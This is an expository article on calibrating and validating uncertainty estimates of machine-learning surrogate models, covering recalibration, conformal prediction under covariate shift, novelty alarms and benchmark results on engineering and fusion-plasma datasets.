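The simplest form of recalibration multiplies every stated σ by the same factor s. *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021) chooses the factor that makes the held-out values most probable, assuming normally distributed errors. For m held-out cases, it is

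$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

Recalibration can multiply a model's error bars by the z-RMS of the held-out cases, so a model with a z-RMS of 2 gets error bars twice as wide. If the errors are normally distributed, the relative standard error of this factor is about 1/√(2m) for m held-out cases, or 10% for 50 cases.

Scaling every error bar by one factor can always correct average calibration, as *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (2023) notes. But it does not change the shape of the predictive distributions, so if the errors have heavy tails, the 99% intervals can still miss too often, as those of Jordahn and colleagues' rescaled networks did. The factor is also an average over the held-out cases. If a surrogate needs a factor of 2 on fastbacks and 4 on estates, an engineer who fits the factor to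 held-out fastbacks alone will leave the error bars for estates half as wide as they should be.

### A fitted monotone map

A more flexible correction replaces the single factor with a function that never decreases. Engineers usually fit it by isotonic regression, which puts no other limit on its shape.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) describes a version of recalibration that maps stated probabilities to observed ones. If a model's errors are normal but twice as large as its σ implies, its 99.9% intervals contain 90% of the true values, so an engineer who wants 90% coverage uses the intervals labeled 99.9%. This version also works when the errors are not normal.

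Another version maps stated variances to squared errors with a function that never decreases. The surrogate called Reversed in the previous section had its widest error bars on its best predictions, so its squared errors fall as its stated variance rises. The best fit is therefore a constant, which gives every car a σ of 4.5 thousandths. This removes the harmful ranking but cannot replace it with a useful one.

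Neither kind of recalibration can reverse the order of two uncertainties. Multiplying by a positive number preserves the order, and a function that never decreases either preserves it or creates ties. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* notes that ties are common because the fitted function consists of flat steps. The map on probabilities also preserves the order when the predictive distributions are normal, because each new interval is μ ± kσ with the same k for every input. For example, if a surrogate gives an estate a smaller σ than a fastback, recalibration cannot make the estate's error bar wider than the fastback's.

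An engineer should therefore draw the confidence curve before recalibrating, because a correction can do little unless the curve falls. The CRPS and the log score are less useful for judging the result, since Wibbeke and colleagues found that they often barely changed after recalibration.

### Split conformal prediction

Recalibration usually comes with no guarantee for a finite dataset. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, provides one under a single assumption. The split version has four steps:

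1. Train the model on one part of the data, then leave it unchanged.
2. Calculate the absolute error, |y − μ|, for each of n held-out cases.
3. Sort these errors and take the k-th smallest, q, where k is (n + 1) times the target coverage, rounded up.
4. Give every new case the interval μ ± q.

With 99 held-out cars and a 90% target, k is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.006, a car with a predicted drag coefficient of 0.295 gets an interval from 0.289 to 0.301.

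If nothing distinguishes the new car from the 99 held-out cars, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all 100 errors are sorted from smallest to largest. The interval contains the true drag if the rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. This holds even if the errors are not normally distributed or the model is poor, although a poor model gets wide intervals. If ties are impossible, the coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of held-out cars.

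The "+ 1" accounts for the new case, and it matters in small samples. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, gives the example of ten held-out errors and a 90% target. The correct choice is the largest of the ten, because the ninth smallest, which would be the natural choice without the "+ 1", gives coverage of only 9/11, or 82%. At the same target, with fewer than nine errors, k is greater than n and the method returns an infinite interval. A 95% target requires at least 19 held-out cases, and a 99.99% target at least 9,999.

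The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the held-out cases and the new case is equally probable. Independent draws from one population satisfy this assumption. Calibrating a surrogate on fastbacks and using it on estates violates it. A designer who considers only fastbacks can also violate it by searching thousands of shapes for the one with the lowest predicted drag. The surrogate is likely to underestimate that shape's drag, and the guarantee does not apply because the shape was not chosen at random.

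Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee is an average over new cases and over possible held-out sets, but an engineer has only one held-out set. With 99 held-out cars and a 90% target, the rule's coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of three percentage points, and about 6% of sets give coverage below 85%.

Conformal intervals guarantee coverage only on average over cases, and this limitation is harder to avoid. According to *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), a method that guarantees coverage at every individual input, with no assumptions about the data, must produce intervals of infinite expected length.

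### Intervals that vary in width

The basic method gives every car an interval of the same width. A common alternative divides each held-out error by the stated σ before sorting, then uses the interval μ ± qσ. Ho, Ortner and Wang (2025) point out in *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* that q then acts as a single scale factor. The intervals have guaranteed average coverage, but the model's ranking of its uncertainties stays the same.

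The quantile-based version does not need a σ, because it starts from quantile regression. For a 90% interval, the network predicts the 5% and 95% quantiles. The usual training loss for a predicted quantile b at level τ is the pinball loss:

$$L_\tau = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-b) & \text{if } y \ge b \\ (1-\tau)\,(b-y) & \text{if } y < b \end{cases}$$

At τ = 0.95, the loss per unit of error is 19 times as large for predicting too low as for predicting too high. The average loss is therefore smallest when only 5% of the true values lie above b.

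The conformal step then corrects the predicted ends of the interval, a(x) and b(x). Each held-out case's score is the larger of a(x) − y and y − b(x), which is positive if the true value y is outside the interval and negative if it is inside. If the network predicts 0.285 to 0.301 and the true drag is 0.304, the score is 0.003. The engineer sorts the scores, picks the k-th smallest as before, and moves both ends outwards by that amount, or inwards if it is negative. The intervals can be asymmetric and vary in width, but the correction is the same for every input.

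In *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates*, Dubey, Bahl and colleagues (2026) show how a single correction can increase overconfidence where data are scarce. Their networks replace slow calculations of how probable particle collisions are at the Large Hadron Collider. They used 5,000 held-out collisions for the correction and 600,000 for testing. One network's intervals were too wide for the common low-energy collisions and too narrow for the rare high-energy ones. The scaled conformal method achieved the right average coverage by narrowing all the intervals, which worsened the overconfidence at high energies.

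Correcting each group separately can help, because the guarantee then holds within each group. But each group needs enough held-out cases, and rare groups have the fewest. Dubey and colleagues ran 100 new calculations in each of ten energy ranges and interpolated between the resulting corrections. The 68% intervals then contained the true answer close to 68% of the time, up to energies where there were too few test cases to tell. This method was possible because they could calculate the true answer at high energies.

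### Weighting the held-out cases

Sometimes an engineer has held-out cases from all the relevant groups, but in the wrong proportions. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, corrects for this. The weight of an input is the density ratio:

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{density of } x \text{ in use}}{\text{density of } x \text{ among the held-out cases}}$$

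The engineer sorts the held-out errors as before, but takes the smallest q for which the errors up to q carry at least 90% of the total weight. That total includes the new case's weight, which the method assigns to an infinite error because the true error is unknown. If the ratio is exactly right and the relation between inputs and outputs has not changed, average coverage is at least 90% under the conditions of use.

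The price is a smaller effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

Suppose that half the cars in use are estates, and that 100 held-out cars contain different numbers of them, in line with their share of the held-out population:

| Estates among 100 held-out cars | Weight of a fastback | Weight of an estate | Effective sample size | Share of total weight at infinity for a new estate | 90% interval for a new estate |
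|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1% | finite |
| 10 | 0.56 | 5 | 36 | 5% | finite |
| 1 | 0.51 | 50 | 4 | 33% | infinite |
| 0 | 0.5 | undefined (division by zero) | – | all | infinite |

When more than 10% of the weight lies at infinity, the finite errors carry less than 90% of it, so the interval is infinitely wide. With about 100 held-out cases, this happens for any input that is more than roughly 11 times as common in use as in the held-out data. If the inputs seen in use do not overlap with the held-out inputs at all, that ratio is infinite, and more held-out data of the same kind cannot help.

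Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test cases to shift two of the five inputs, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a 90% coverage target. Ordinary split conformal intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, and weighted ones covered 90.8%. The weighted intervals' coverage varied more between repetitions, by as much as expected from their smaller effective sample size.

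Pournaderi gives a general condition for that variation. When the ratio is known, the deviation of the deployed rule's coverage from the target shrinks like 1/√n if and only if the average squared weight is finite, however large the largest possible weight is. In the row with ten estates, the standard deviation of coverage would be about five percentage points instead of three, even if estates were no harder to predict.

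Engineers rarely know the density ratio, but they can estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish inputs in use from held-out inputs, as Lawal and colleagues did in their benchmark. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of coming from use, the weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). On the wing data, estimated weights gave an average coverage of 91.0%. One of the two classifiers sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped its probabilities at 0.99.

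The finite-sample guarantee no longer holds when the ratio is estimated. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) instead limits the weights and chooses them so that the weighted held-out inputs resemble the inputs in use. A selective version also drops new inputs that have no held-out counterparts, and its coverage result applies only to the inputs it keeps. In tests on classifying molecules, the approach more than halved the gap between actual and intended coverage compared with existing methods.

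### Where the inputs do not overlap

The weighting method gives infinite intervals, and any other method with the same guarantee has the same problem. As the first section explained, laws of airflow that differ only for estates fit fastback data equally well. For any drag value y, one such law gives every estate a drag of y. A method that learns only from fastbacks and guarantees 90% coverage on estates under every law must therefore include each possible y in an estate's interval with at least 90% probability. If y can be any number, the interval's expected length is infinite. If physics limits drag coefficients to between 0.2 and 0.5, the expected length is at least 90% of that range, or 0.27, which is too wide to help choose a design.

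Two published theorems extend this argument. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) assumes that inputs from the conditions of use are available without their outputs, and that the relation between inputs and outputs is the same in both settings. It proves that a finite-sample coverage guarantee still requires prediction sets of infinite expected length unless the engineer knows either the density ratio or the distribution of outputs for each input. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) proves that, for classifiers, guaranteeing 90% coverage without labelled cases from the new setting requires prediction sets that, in the worst case, contain at least 90% of all classes on average.

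Both theorems concern guarantees that hold for every possible distribution, and weaker guarantees are still possible. Yang and colleagues also constructed intervals whose coverage approaches the target as data accumulate, provided that the inputs in the old and new settings overlap and the engineer estimates either the ratio or the distribution of the errors well. For inputs outside the overlap, the engineer needs labelled cases from the new setting or a physical assumption that links it to the old one. Without either, the remaining option is to recognise unfamiliar inputs and send them to the simulator.

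### Novelty alarms

A novelty alarm calculates how unusual an input is and flags it above some threshold. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-m)^\top S^{-1}(z-m)}$$

Here z is the input or the network's features for it, and m and S are the mean and covariance matrix of z over the training data. The distance accounts for how much each quantity normally varies. If roof lengths in the training data have a standard deviation of 5 cm, a roof 20 cm longer than average is four units away, but if the standard deviation is 20 cm, it is only one unit away. Engineers set the threshold so that, for example, 1% of familiar inputs exceed it. This fixes the rate of false alarms but not the share of unfamiliar inputs that the alarm will catch.

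Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, built such an alarm for interatomic potentials. These surrogates predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one, in place of a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. The alarm gives each atom an extrapolation grade in three steps:

1. Describe the atom's surroundings by about 130 features, which the potential has mostly computed already.
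2. Find the nearest cluster of training atoms of the same element, and calculate the Mahalanobis distance to it.
3. Divide by that cluster's threshold, which is the median distance of its training atoms plus three standard deviations (estimated in a way that resists outliers).

A grade above 1 means an atom's surroundings are unusual compared with the training data, although 2% to 5% of the training atoms also have grades above 1. Calculating the grade increases a simulation's computing time by between less than 1% and about 6%.

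The grade responds to gaps in the training data. A potential trained on one large collection of materials, OMat24, flagged 28.9% of the atoms in another collection, SMAX, while a second potential trained on both flagged 3.0%. The first potential's average force error was 0.123 eV/Å on unflagged atoms and 8.4 eV/Å on flagged ones, although a few extreme cases account for much of the second figure.

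A flag does not mean the prediction is wrong. On a benchmark of crystal energies close to the training data, the grade flagged 20.1% of the structures. Removing them lowered the average error only from 17.7 to 16.3 meV per atom, which implies an average error of about 23 meV per atom for the flagged structures. In a test on the thermal conductivity of 103 materials, the grade flagged two, and the potential had predicted both accurately.

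A prediction can be wrong even when the alarm does not flag it. Lysogorskiy and colleagues first considered using the 65 features in the network's last hidden layer, which all depend on just 17 numbers. When an atom has seven or more neighbours, unfamiliar surroundings can therefore produce the same features as familiar ones and go undetected, a problem called feature collapse. An alarm based on another set of features ranked the force errors better than the final choice did, but it did not flag stretched crystals in any of six tests. As the atoms moved apart, these features shrank towards zero, which was within the training range.

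The grade also does not estimate how large the error is. Its rank correlation with the force error was 0.64 on SMAX but only 0.29 on new OMat24 structures. In a smaller test, the spread of a three-network ensemble ranked errors better but required three times as much computation. At very high grades, the median error stopped rising while the largest errors continued to grow. Lysogorskiy and colleagues call the grade "calibrated" because they set every threshold by the same rule; it is not a probability of error. An engineer needs labelled cases from the intended application to find out how large the errors are at a given grade.

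### A pre-registered test on fusion plasmas

*A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (Vakhshouri, 2026) tested conformal intervals, weighting, recalibration and alarms together. In a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion device, plasma pressure rises steeply near the plasma's edge, in a region called the pedestal. If the rise is too steep, instabilities grow there. A physics code needs minutes to hours to calculate their growth rate for one plasma state, while a surrogate model that approximates the code needs milliseconds.

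The main test used 38,879 simulated plasma states resembling those of the JET tokamak, with growth rates from 0 (stable) to 0.59. The surrogate was an ensemble of five networks. Before seeing any results, Vakhshouri wrote a plan setting out the hypotheses, the pass criteria and the ways of splitting the data. The plan is available only on request. Vakhshouri reported the failures as well as the successes.

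The splits varied triangularity, which describes how D-shaped the plasma's cross-section is. In the hard shift, the training and held-out states came from the 70% with the lowest triangularity, and the 11,664 test states came from the rest, so the two groups did not overlap. In the soft shift, the test states favoured high triangularity but overlapped with the others. All intervals had a 90% target:

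| Test states | Method | Coverage | Infinite intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Split conformal | 89.9% | none |
| Soft shift | Split conformal | 89.0% | none |
| Soft shift | Weighted conformal | 91.1% | 7.7% |
| Hard shift | Split conformal | 85.3% | none |
| Hard shift | Weighted conformal | at least 99.7% | 99.7% |

Vakhshouri's prediction that coverage would fall below 85% under the hard shift narrowly failed. The average error rose by only about a quarter, from 0.0083 to 0.0106. The ordinary intervals turned out to be far more useful than the infinite ones, but only simulations of the new shapes could show that. Weighting also helped little under the soft shift. If the 91.1% counts infinite intervals as successes, the finite ones covered about 90.4%.

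Simulating some of the new shapes restored coverage. Vakhshouri applied split conformal prediction to 10, 30 or 100 labelled cases from the high-triangularity group, without retraining the surrogate. The theoretical columns below follow from the ranking argument for exchangeable cases:

| Labelled cases | Error used | Average coverage, theory | Average coverage, measured | Interval | Coverage in the worst 5% of draws, theory |
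|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | largest | 90.9% | 91.5% | ±0.055 | below 74% |
| 30 | 28th smallest | 90.3% | 90.3% | ±0.026 | below 81% |
| 100 | 91st smallest | 90.1% | 90.4% | ±0.024 | below 85% |

Ten labelled cases give the right average coverage, but the intervals are twice as wide as with 30. Going from 30 to 100 barely narrows them but makes the coverage more dependable, which matters because an engineer draws the cases only once. In Vakhshouri's repeated draws of 30 cases, the worst 5% of draws had coverage of 82% or less, close to the theoretical figure.

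The average again hid low coverage in one group of states. With one interval width for all states in the random split, coverage was about 95% for stable and nearly stable states but 78.4% for those with growth rates above 0.2. Vakhshouri grouped the states by their true growth rate, which can make even good intervals look poor. But separate corrections for different ranges of the predicted growth rate raised coverage in the low group to 88.4%, so most of the shortfall was a real fault in the intervals.

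The alarms gave mixed results. A randomly chosen high-triangularity state had a larger ensemble spread than a familiar one 63% of the time, and a larger Mahalanobis distance 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The spread alarm flagged only 2% of the shifted states, but the true value lay outside the interval for 92% of those. Sending every state flagged by either alarm to the physics code meant simulating 22.7% of the shifted states, and the intervals contained the true value for 92.5% of the rest. Vakhshouri had not planned this last analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the registered tests.

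In a further registered test with another surrogate, letting the ensemble choose which new shapes to simulate reduced the number of simulations needed to close half of the accuracy gap from 119 to 107. This was a saving of 10%, against a registered goal of 30%. The 30 cases that set the interval width still had to be chosen at random, because cases that the model selects are not exchangeable with the rest.

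Vakhshouri also tested the alarms on five plasma states from real machines, and the surrogate gave no prediction for any of them. For the DIII-D tokamak, every overall quantity, such as size and current, lay within the training range, but the networks' predictions diverged because the pressure profile was more peaked than any typical training profile. A separate surrogate, trained on a different physics code, predicted a growth rate of 0.11 for a JET plasma, whereas the code gave 1.81. The ensemble spread for that prediction was 5.9 times the alarm threshold. That surrogate's alarm flagged all three machines absent from training and none of the three plasma states included in it, but six cases are too few to estimate how often it would miss an unfamiliar plasma.

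## Benchmark experiments at increasing distance from the training data

Vakhshouri tested one kind of surrogate on one new range of plasma shapes, where its intervals lost about five points of coverage. Other methods, or the same method on other data, might do much better or much worse, so researchers run many methods on many datasets under the same rules.

### Two earlier benchmarks

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, measured how often 95% intervals contained the true value on nine public regression datasets, without distribution shift. The intervals from Gaussian processes contained 96% of the true values on average, but those from ensembles of 40 neural networks contained only 63%. On data from a power plant, the ensembles' intervals contained 40% of the true values and were a quarter as wide as those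 from the Gaussian process.

Much of that shortfall probably came from how the researchers built the intervals. Their networks did not output a variance, so the intervals reflected only the disagreement between networks and left out the noise in the data. Later ensembles whose members also output a variance had at least 92% coverage on similar data, including the power plant data. Kompa and colleagues tested only image classifiers on shifted data. As they distorted the images more strongly, the classifiers listed more candidate labels, but not enough to maintain coverage.

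In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) trained regression networks to predict numbers from images, such as the number of cells in a synthetic microscope picture. They used held-out data to adjust all the 90% prediction intervals. When the training and test pictures had the same range of counts, the intervals from all five common methods they compared contained the true count about 90% of the time. They then trained on pictures with 51 to 150 cells and tested on pictures with 1 to 200. The best method was an ensemble of five networks that each output a mean and a variance, and its intervals contained the true count 58.7% of the time.

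About half of those test pictures had counts within the training range. If the ensemble kept its 90% coverage on them, it covered only about 27% of the others. Gustafsson and colleagues also built three intermediate versions, and coverage fell each time the range of test counts widened. On six datasets of real images, such as skin lesions and satellite photographs, none of the five methods reached 90% coverage.

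The 2026 benchmark by Lawal and colleagues extends this work to tables of engineering measurements, where the shift follows a variable engineers can usually observe in advance, such as temperature or speed. It also measures how often a method abstains, and whether tuning a model on familiar data helps on unfamiliar data. The paper cites neither of the earlier benchmarks and overlooks the cell-counting experiment when it describes previous tests of graded shift as limited to classification.

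### How the 2026 benchmark builds its shifts

Each of the seven datasets has a variable along which an engineer might plausibly go beyond the training data:

| Dataset | Predicted quantity | Training data | Test data under hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Strength | Specimens up to 28 days old | Older specimens |
| Energy | Heating load of a building | Glazing ratio up to 25% | Glazing ratio of 40% |
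| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% |
| Yacht | Resistance of the hull | Froude number (speed relative to hull length) up to 0.35 | Higher Froude numbers |
| Naval | Wear of a ship's turbine compressor | Speeds up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
| Engines | Remaining life of a jet engine | Compressor faults only | A second group that also has fan faults |
| Air quality | Carbon monoxide level | Before 1 December 2004 | From that date on |

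The first five are extrapolations. The last two are the cases in which the relation between inputs and output changes.

For the milder, overlapping shift, which the benchmark calls soft, chance decides whether a case is available for training. If z is the number of standard deviations by which the shift variable exceeds its average, that probability is

$$\pi(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.5z}}$$

An average case has a 50% chance of being available for training, and a case two standard deviations above the average has a 5% chance. Cases that are not available for training go into the test set. The ratio of test to training density is proportional to (1 − π)/π, where π is a case's chance of being available for training. This equals exp(1.5z), where z is the number of standard deviations above the average, so the researchers know the exact weights for weighted conformal prediction. The engine data have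 no numerical shift variable, so their training set contains every engine from the first group and a random fifth of the second.

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods and repeated each experiment five times. They used only training data to choose all the settings, such as a network's size or a Gaussian process's kernel. For most methods, they fitted several candidates to 80% of the training rows and kept the one with the lowest average interval score on the other 20%. For a 95% interval, that score is the interval's width plus 40 times any distance by which the true value lies outside it.

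This rule puts the researchers in the position of an engineer before deployment, who cannot tune a model on concrete that has not yet aged. If they had picked the settings that worked best on the older specimens, every method would have looked better than it would be in use. The weighted method does use the new inputs, though not their outputs, which is realistic only if the engineer knows in advance which cases the model will be used on.

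### Coverage at each distance

The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals, averaged over the seven datasets. The last column gives the average interval width under hard shift, as a share of each dataset's full output range.

| Method | In distribution | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
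| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| NGBoost (trees that predict a normal distribution) | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Quantile random forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Boosted quantile trees | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 0.25 |
| Quantile neural network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 0.27 |
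| Split conformal, on trees | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformal quantile regression, on trees | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal quantile regression, on trees | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% of the cases it answers | 0.36 |

In distribution, the intervals from the four conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of true values on every dataset, as expected from their guarantee. The neural networks that output a variance came close to this coverage without a guarantee. The boosted quantile trees were overconfident even in distribution and covered only 68% on the small yacht dataset.

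Under soft shift, average coverage fell by a few points for most methods, but the losses were uneven. Lawal and colleagues divided each test set into three to five groups, for example by the age of the concrete, and most methods covered 5 to 10 points less in the worst group than on average. Some of that gap is due to chance, because the worst of several groups will always look worse than the average and some groups may have had as few as 15 cases. But on the three datasets where the groups were bands of the shift variable itself, coverage was worst in the band furthest from the training data.

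Under hard shift, the intervals from the 11 methods that always answer covered 40% to 75% of the true values. Coverage averaged 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the other two. The size of the prediction errors explains much of the difference between datasets. The typical error grew by a factor of 1.4 on the power plant dataset and 70 on the yacht dataset, and coverage generally fell most where errors grew most (rank correlation 0.74). However, the three methods with the smallest average errors under hard shift covered only 40% to 55%, because their intervals did not widen enough.

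In the air-quality data, coverage dropped as soon as winter came, so an engineer may get little warning. In a separate run on every hour after 1 December, a Gaussian process's prediction intervals covered between 69% and 74% of measurements in each month from December to March. On held-out hours from before that date, all four methods in this run had covered between 93% and 97%, so a check in November would have found nothing wrong.

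### What abstention costs

The weighted conformal method kept its coverage close to 95% in most settings, but under hard shift it returned an infinite interval for 85% of the test cases on average. Its effective sample size largely determined how often it answered under soft shift:

| Dataset | Effective sample, soft shift | Abstains, soft shift | Abstains, hard shift | Coverage when it answers, hard shift |
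|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 97% | 67% |
| Energy | 12 | 54% | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 100% | – |
| Naval | 130 | 0% | 100% | – |
| Engines | 203 | 1% | 37% | 97% |
| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 68% | 95% |

A 95% interval needs at least 19 equally weighted held-out cases, so the theory predicts the frequent abstention on the yacht and energy data. Better estimates of the weights would not have reduced it. On the six datasets where Lawal and colleagues knew the exact weights, using them raised abstention under soft shift from 26% to 28%. To get intervals more often, an engineer needs more held-out cases near the new conditions.

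Abstention was the right response to the five extrapolations. The few answers the method gave there were not always reliable. It answered for only about eight concrete specimens per run, and its intervals covered 67% of them, a rough figure given so few cases.

It gave predictions far more often on the engines and the air-quality sensor, and covered nearly all of those cases. This was partly luck, because reweighting the inputs cannot correct for a new fault or an ageing sensor.

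### Three ways the intervals failed

Lawal and colleagues trace the failures to three mechanisms, which depend on how each type of model behaves where it has no data.

A decision tree cuts the range of the inputs into boxes and predicts the same value throughout each box. Every input beyond the last cut falls into an outermost box, so the prediction and its interval stop changing there. In the energy data, a building's heating load rises with its glazing. Two of the tree-based methods, trained on glazing ratios up to 25%, predicted 22.8 kWh/m² at 25% and the same value at 40%, where the true average was 25.4. For the tree-based methods that always answer, the intervals contained the true value for between 2% and 4% of these buildings and for none of the fast yachts.

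The conformal versions did no better, because they computed their correction from held-out buildings with at most 25% glazing, for which the intervals were already in the right place. Constant predictions beyond the training range do less harm when the output changes little there, which may be why conformal methods built on trees had the best interval scores on the concrete and naval data.

**Gaussian processes achieve high coverage through wide intervals.** The kernel determines how quickly the error bars widen to their prior width. With a squared-exponential kernel, the Gaussian process covered every naval test case, but its intervals were on average twice as wide as the entire range of outputs, so they excluded almost nothing. On the energy data, the same kernel covered 8% of test cases.

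Under hard shift, the deep ensemble's intervals were generally wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across datasets, but they contained only 60% of the true values. The networks disagreed more on harder cases, but they also shared some errors, which can't be detected from their disagreement. If the errors were normally distributed around zero, 60% coverage would mean the intervals were too narrow by a factor of 2.3.

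An engineer with some labelled cases from the new conditions could estimate the right factor and keep the useful ranking. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor fitted to the training conditions would help, but the ensemble's good coverage in distribution suggests that this factor would be close to 1. Split conformal intervals have the same width for every input, so rescaling could not make their width informative.

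### Tuning on familiar data

Engineers usually choose a model's settings by testing candidates on held-out data. Lawal and colleagues checked whether the benefit of this tuning carries over to new conditions. For 280 combinations of method, dataset and run, they compared how much tuning improved the interval score on held-out training data with how much it improved the score on the test data.

| Test data | Rank correlation between the two improvements | Tuned model beats the default |
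|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 0.33 | 59% of cases |
| Soft shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Under hard shift, a larger gain in tuning said almost nothing about the gain in use, and the tuned model was as likely to lose to the default as to beat it. The average effect was near zero, but individual effects could be very large, most clearly when tuning replaced the squared-exponential kernel with a Matérn one:

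| Dataset and method | Coverage with squared-exponential kernel | Coverage with tuned kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Naval, Gaussian process | 100% | 80% |
| Naval, conformal Gaussian process | 100% | 54% |
| Energy, Gaussian process | 8% | 48% |
| Energy, conformal Gaussian process | 25% | 72% |

Karvonen and Oates's advice to prefer Matérn kernels would have helped with the buildings but reduced coverage for the ships. For the ships, the interval score of the conformal version also became about five times as bad, so the narrower intervals did not make up for the extra misses. Held-out data from the training range can show which kernel fits best there, but not how fast the correlation should fall beyond that range, which determines the intervals. Lawal and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for several kernels when a model must extrapolate. If kernels that fit the training data equally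 well give widely different intervals for a new building, the choice of kernel largely determines those intervals, and the engineer should not rely on any one kernel.

### What constructed shifts leave out

Researchers who construct a shift know which variable they changed and what the true outputs are. They can test the same trained model on both sides of the boundary, and with known weights they can separate the effect of a small sample from the effect of a bad estimate. This is rarely possible with real records, because several things change at once. *Shifts 2.0* (2022), for example, includes a dataset on the power consumption of cargo ships. Weather and operating conditions vary, and marine growth on the hull gradually changes how much power a ship needs in the same conditions.

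*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) argues that real shifts are a better test of methods for practical use than shifts made by removing training data. The image benchmark supports this, because testing only on its synthetic cell pictures would have made a novelty alarm look much more reliable than it was on ultrasound images of the heart. Gustafsson and colleagues added the alarm to a mean-variance network and set it to flag 5% of familiar images. On the cell pictures, the alarm withheld 46% of the predictions, and coverage rose from 54% for all predictions to 89% for the rest. For the ultrasound images, they trained the network on volumes of the left ventricle after it contracts and tested it on the larger volumes before contraction. The alarm withheld 29% of those predictions, but coverage rose only from 73% to 75%.

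Constructed shifts can be a tougher test than real ones. Of the seven datasets Lawal and colleagues used, only the air-quality data came from a field deployment over time, and it produced the mildest hard shift, with coverage between 71% and 92%. The severity of the other shifts depends on where the researchers placed the boundary, and they tried only one boundary per dataset and one steepness for the soft shift. A figure such as 46% for extrapolation is therefore an average over these choices, and the loss may differ elsewhere.

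Public datasets also limit which shifts researchers can construct. According to *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of industrial data, 53 existing tabular datasets may contain drift over time, but only 15 have the timestamps needed to split them by date, as industrial teams commonly do. Researchers also need to know which machine produced each row. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated split conformal intervals on random rows instead of whole engines, coverage on new engines fell from 96% to 90%, even without a shift. In the worst band of remaining life, it fell from 90% to 78%. Rows from an engine in the training data are easier to predict, so the held-out errors were too small. This mistake could not have been detected in a dataset without engine numbers.

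The 12 methods do not include tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables, often synthetic ones. The engineer supplies a training set as part of the input, and the network predicts new cases without further training. In *TabReliBench*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these models on random splits of 81 regression datasets. The models' 90% intervals usually contained close to 90% of the true values, without any correction.

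*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compared one such model, TabPFN v2.5, with Gaussian processes on engineering problems. On a buckling problem with 40 training cases and little noise, the Gaussian process had a typical error of 0.17 (in standard deviations of the output), but its 95% intervals were on average only 0.04 wide. TabPFN's typical error was larger, at 0.42, but its intervals were 0.66 wide and it incurred almost no penalty for misses. With 160 cases, the Gaussian process had the better interval score. Johnson and colleagues tested the models across the range covered by the training cases, as Zhao and colleagues did with their random splits, so neither study measured how wide the intervals become outside that range.

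### Whether the methods are equally good

Lawal and colleagues found no systematic difference between the 11 methods that always answer. They used the Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each dataset, here by interval score, and then averages each method's ranks. For N datasets, k methods and average ranks R_j, the statistic is

$$Q = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(R_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

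Under hard shift, the average ranks ranged from 4.4 for the quantile forest to 7.9 for NGBoost, which gives a Q of about 8. If the methods were interchangeable, Q would be about k − 1, or 10, and differences at least this large would occur 63% of the time.

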